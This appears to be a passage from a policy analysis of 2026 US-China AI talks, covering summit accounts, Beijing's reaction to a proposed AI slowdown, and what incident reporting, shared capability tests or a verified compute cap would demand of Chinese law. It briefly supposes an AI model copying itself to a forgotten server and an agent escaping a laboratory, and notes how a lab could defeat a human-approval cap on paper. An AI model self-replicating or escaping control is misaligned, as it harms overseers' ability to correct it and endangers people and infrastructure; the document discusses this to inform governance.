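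During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, China and the United States agreed on a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and a channel for AI incidents. The next exchange was scheduled for November, according to China's official list of outcomes in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House described the same two agreements but called the technology "super intelligence". The White House did not define an incident. Before the summit, American officials had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

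The two governments' accounts of the next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, differ much more. Trump spoke of joint guardrails, which BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) calls "minimum guardrails". A day later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) gives China's account.

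| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails | The leaders agreed on them | No mention; Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks |
| Military decisions | Humans should always be involved | No mention |
| Superintelligence | The leaders discussed it without defining it | No mention; Xi said AI must always remain under human control |

The omissions don't prove that Xi disagreed, but they let Beijing deny later that it promised anything. The incident channel is a firmer commitment because both governments announced it in writing. The guardrails are unlikely to include a limit on AI development, since Trump used the same talks to warn that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

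China's most ambitious proposal is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang suggested in July 2025. Xi repeated the proposal that autumn, but AI Safety in China reported that details were still sparse. Asia Times reports that China also formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, at the Shanghai AI conference in July 2026. An organisation of such countries could share training and standards, but it could not limit the American laboratories closest to self-improvement.

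Washington is unlikely to let an international body limit self-improving AI. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said after the September summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Beijing can therefore support global rules without much risk that it will soon have to obey strict ones.

### The response to calls for a slower pace

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay proposing to slow frontier AI to gain time to manage its risks. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed it. But Amodei also asked Washington to withhold advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to stop Chinese companies from using restricted chips in foreign data centres (Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world, but also that a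 global slowdown would need China's cooperation. Chinese officials must have seen this as a request to slow down and stay behind.

Two days later, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun dismissed the essay as "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The state-backed tabloid Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook" for containing China. But its editorial also accepted that there is a risk of losing control of AI, and argued that excluding China would increase that risk (The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026)).

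Guo was milder the next day. He called for prompt safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control" and wanted the United Nations to play the main role, according to Free Press Journal's *China Calls For Global AI Governance Framework Amid Rising Concerns*. TC260 had published Framework 3.0, with its warning about recursive self-improvement, on the day of Guo's first response. Beijing seems to have objected far more to Amodei's plan for China than to his description of the danger.

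Beijing also rejected a plan that the American government did not support. Trump dismissed calls to slow down, saying "whoever wins AI wins". After the Washington summit, García Herrero (2026) concluded in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* that neither government intends to slow down.

Some Chinese scholars take such warnings more seriously. At a safety forum during the Shanghai conference in July, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Zhou Bowen, head of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, joined foreign experts to discuss topics including recursive self-improvement, according to AI Safety in China. Zhou's views could affect policy because he also leads TC260's working group on AI safety. In late 2025, AI Safety in China described a report co-led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences that proposed a UN-centred system for managing frontier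 risks. All this came before Amodei's essay, so it shows that the scholars are concerned about the danger, but not that they would support his plan.

### Beijing's reasons to refuse

Whether a limit would freeze the American lead depends on its design. If both countries stopped training new models, the best Chinese model would stay about three months behind. But if both agreed never to use more than 10²⁶ FLOP on one model, American companies would probably reach the cap first, because they have about seven times as much computing power. Chinese companies could then catch up. Beijing should therefore prefer a cap, and Washington should prefer a pause. Bessent has called keeping the American lead "of utmost importance".

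China's record on nuclear weapons suggests that it takes this objection seriously. It has declined to join American and Russian limits while its own arsenal is much smaller. By the same logic, it might discuss a limit on AI only after catching up.

American chip controls are another obstacle. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asks what cooperation on frontier safety would look like while the United States restricts China's access to computing power. Analysts at Fudan call chips the most easily verified test of each side's sincerity. Trust is low by that test, because Washington tightened its controls again just before the Shenzhen meeting.

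But China accepted modest agreements, the Lima statement and the incident channel, while the controls were in force. In May 2026 Washington reportedly approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to about ten Chinese companies, up to 75,000 chips each. According to Gewirtz, Chinese regulators were stopping the companies from going ahead because they feared dependence on American suppliers. Lifting the controls might therefore please Beijing less than American negotiators expect.

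McGuire draws the opposite lesson in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, arguing that Beijing will not negotiate on AI safety in good faith and that only narrow talks combined with maximum pressure on export controls can change its calculations. The record gives his argument limited support. Beijing eventually agreed, under pressure, to talk, but it has not yet agreed to any significant concession, and Gewirtz says the controls were one reason it refused to talk at first.

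Beijing also worries about verification. According to the Fudan analysis, Chinese officials feared tampering and hidden backdoors in the H200 chips because the chips had to pass through the United States for testing. Foreign inspectors inside a laboratory would be far more intrusive. China accepts international inspections of its chemical industry under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so it doesn't reject inspection on principle. But chemical inspectors can look for particular substances, while inspectors checking for self-improvement might need to see the code and experiment logs that contain a laboratory's most valuable secrets.

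### Its reasons to accept

In theory, fear of an American breakthrough should make a limit attractive to Beijing, because the limit would bind the country that is ahead. Matt Sheehan heard conflicting accounts of how Chinese officials reacted to Mythos. Some treated it as one more cyber problem, while others seemed shaken and wanted to talk. But in the past, fear of falling behind has mostly led Beijing to help its companies catch up, as it did after ChatGPT's release. A limit would be the better response only if Beijing believed Washington would comply.

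Exposure to accidents is a stronger reason to agree. An AI agent that escaped from a laboratory in California could damage hospitals and banks in China, and one that escaped in Hangzhou could do the same in America. Building better models of its own would only partly protect a country from such an accident. The incident channel suggests both governments recognise this.

Bessent wanted the talks to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" such as terrorists and criminals. Sheehan thinks Chinese officials worry less than American ones about foreign terrorists, and much more about the United States. Gewirtz disagrees, because he sees the Party as obsessed with worst cases. If Sheehan is right, talks about preventing accidents are more likely to succeed than talks about preventing misuse.

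Beijing could also present a limit as consistent with its past statements. Xi has committed China to human control of AI, and one of the country's seven top leaders warned against unrestrained AI competition at Davos in January 2025, according to AI Safety in China. These statements would make an agreement easier to defend at home, but they do not make one much more likely, because a government can promise human control without naming any experiment it would forbid.

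### What three agreements would require of Chinese law

The two countries could share reports of incidents, adopt common tests for dangerous capabilities, or set a verified cap on training or automated AI research. China's existing rules could cover most of what the first two would require.

| Agreement | What Chinese law would need | Closest existing instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | A duty to report dangerous behaviour inside laboratories, and a procedure for sharing summaries abroad | CAC's rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents |
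| Common tests | A shared standard, and a duty to apply it to unreleased models | A TC260 standard, enforced through ethics review |
| Verified cap | Licences, a power to stop work, and access for inspectors | None is sufficient |

#### Incident reports

CAC could probably add AI incidents to its reporting rules without a new law. It could use the severity grades in TC260's emergency guide, once the guide had a category for loss of control.

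If the imaginary Shanghai laboratory's model copied itself to a forgotten server, staff would have to report the incident to the CAC. The CAC could remove the company's name from the report and warn Washington about the flaw that let the model copy itself. American laboratories could then check their own systems for the same flaw.

If the channel covered only threats to national security, as the American proposal suggested, it would exclude near misses like the forgotten server, which are the most useful warnings. Both governments would also hesitate to describe a flaw that the other could exploit before anyone fixed it. According to Kimmel, in *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety*, earlier talks sometimes turned into "energetic airings of grievances". A short standard form might help to avoid that.

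Sharing reports would not limit self-improvement. It would help officials learn when a limit was becoming necessary.

#### Common tests

Sheehan has low hopes for a grand bargain and prefers technical talks about testing. He says Chinese laboratories test for frontier risks far less than American ones do, partly because complying with domestic rules already takes much of their effort. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) also recommends a modest exchange of technical practice, with export controls and open-source policy left out of the talks.

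China has organizations that could take part in an agreement to limit self-improving AI. Leading institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association in early 2025 as a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) calls its creation a pivotal moment for frontier AI governance in China. The Shanghai AI Laboratory already tests for uncontrolled AI research, and TC260 could turn an agreed test into a recommended national standard.

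For example, both countries could give their agents the same 50 machine-learning research tasks and count how many each agent completes without help. They could agree on the method and keep the scores secret. They would need to be careful with the tasks, because a good test of a dangerous skill can also help developers train a model in it.

A voluntary standard would probably not be enough. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that none of the Chinese companies that signed the international safety commitments made in Seoul in 2024 had fulfilled them, though companies elsewhere had also complied unevenly. MIIT and the science ministry could require the test in ethics reviews, which cover unreleased models. They would still have to decide what a laboratory must do when its agent scores too high.

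#### A verified cap

A cap would require much more lawmaking. The training licence would require a State Council regulation or a national AI law, and the legislature's Standing Committee would probably also have to ratify the agreement. The draft export controls define large models, but only for exports.

A cap on training compute would be the easier kind of limit to verify. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in practice, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 32,000 chips running for 90 days. Inspectors could look for data centres of that size and check their electricity use without reading any code.

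But such a cap would not cover much of the work that leads to self-improvement. An experiment that runs for a day on 100 of the same chips takes about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. A laboratory's agents could run nearly 29,000 of these experiments before using as much computing power as one training run at the cap. More efficient training would also weaken the cap, just as it would weaken the export thresholds.

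A cap on automated research would address this directly, for example by requiring a person to choose and approve every experiment. Inspectors could not tell from electricity use whether anyone had done so, and would need to compare the agents' logs with the staff's records. Even then, a laboratory could comply on paper by having one engineer approve 500 experiments a day without properly reviewing them.
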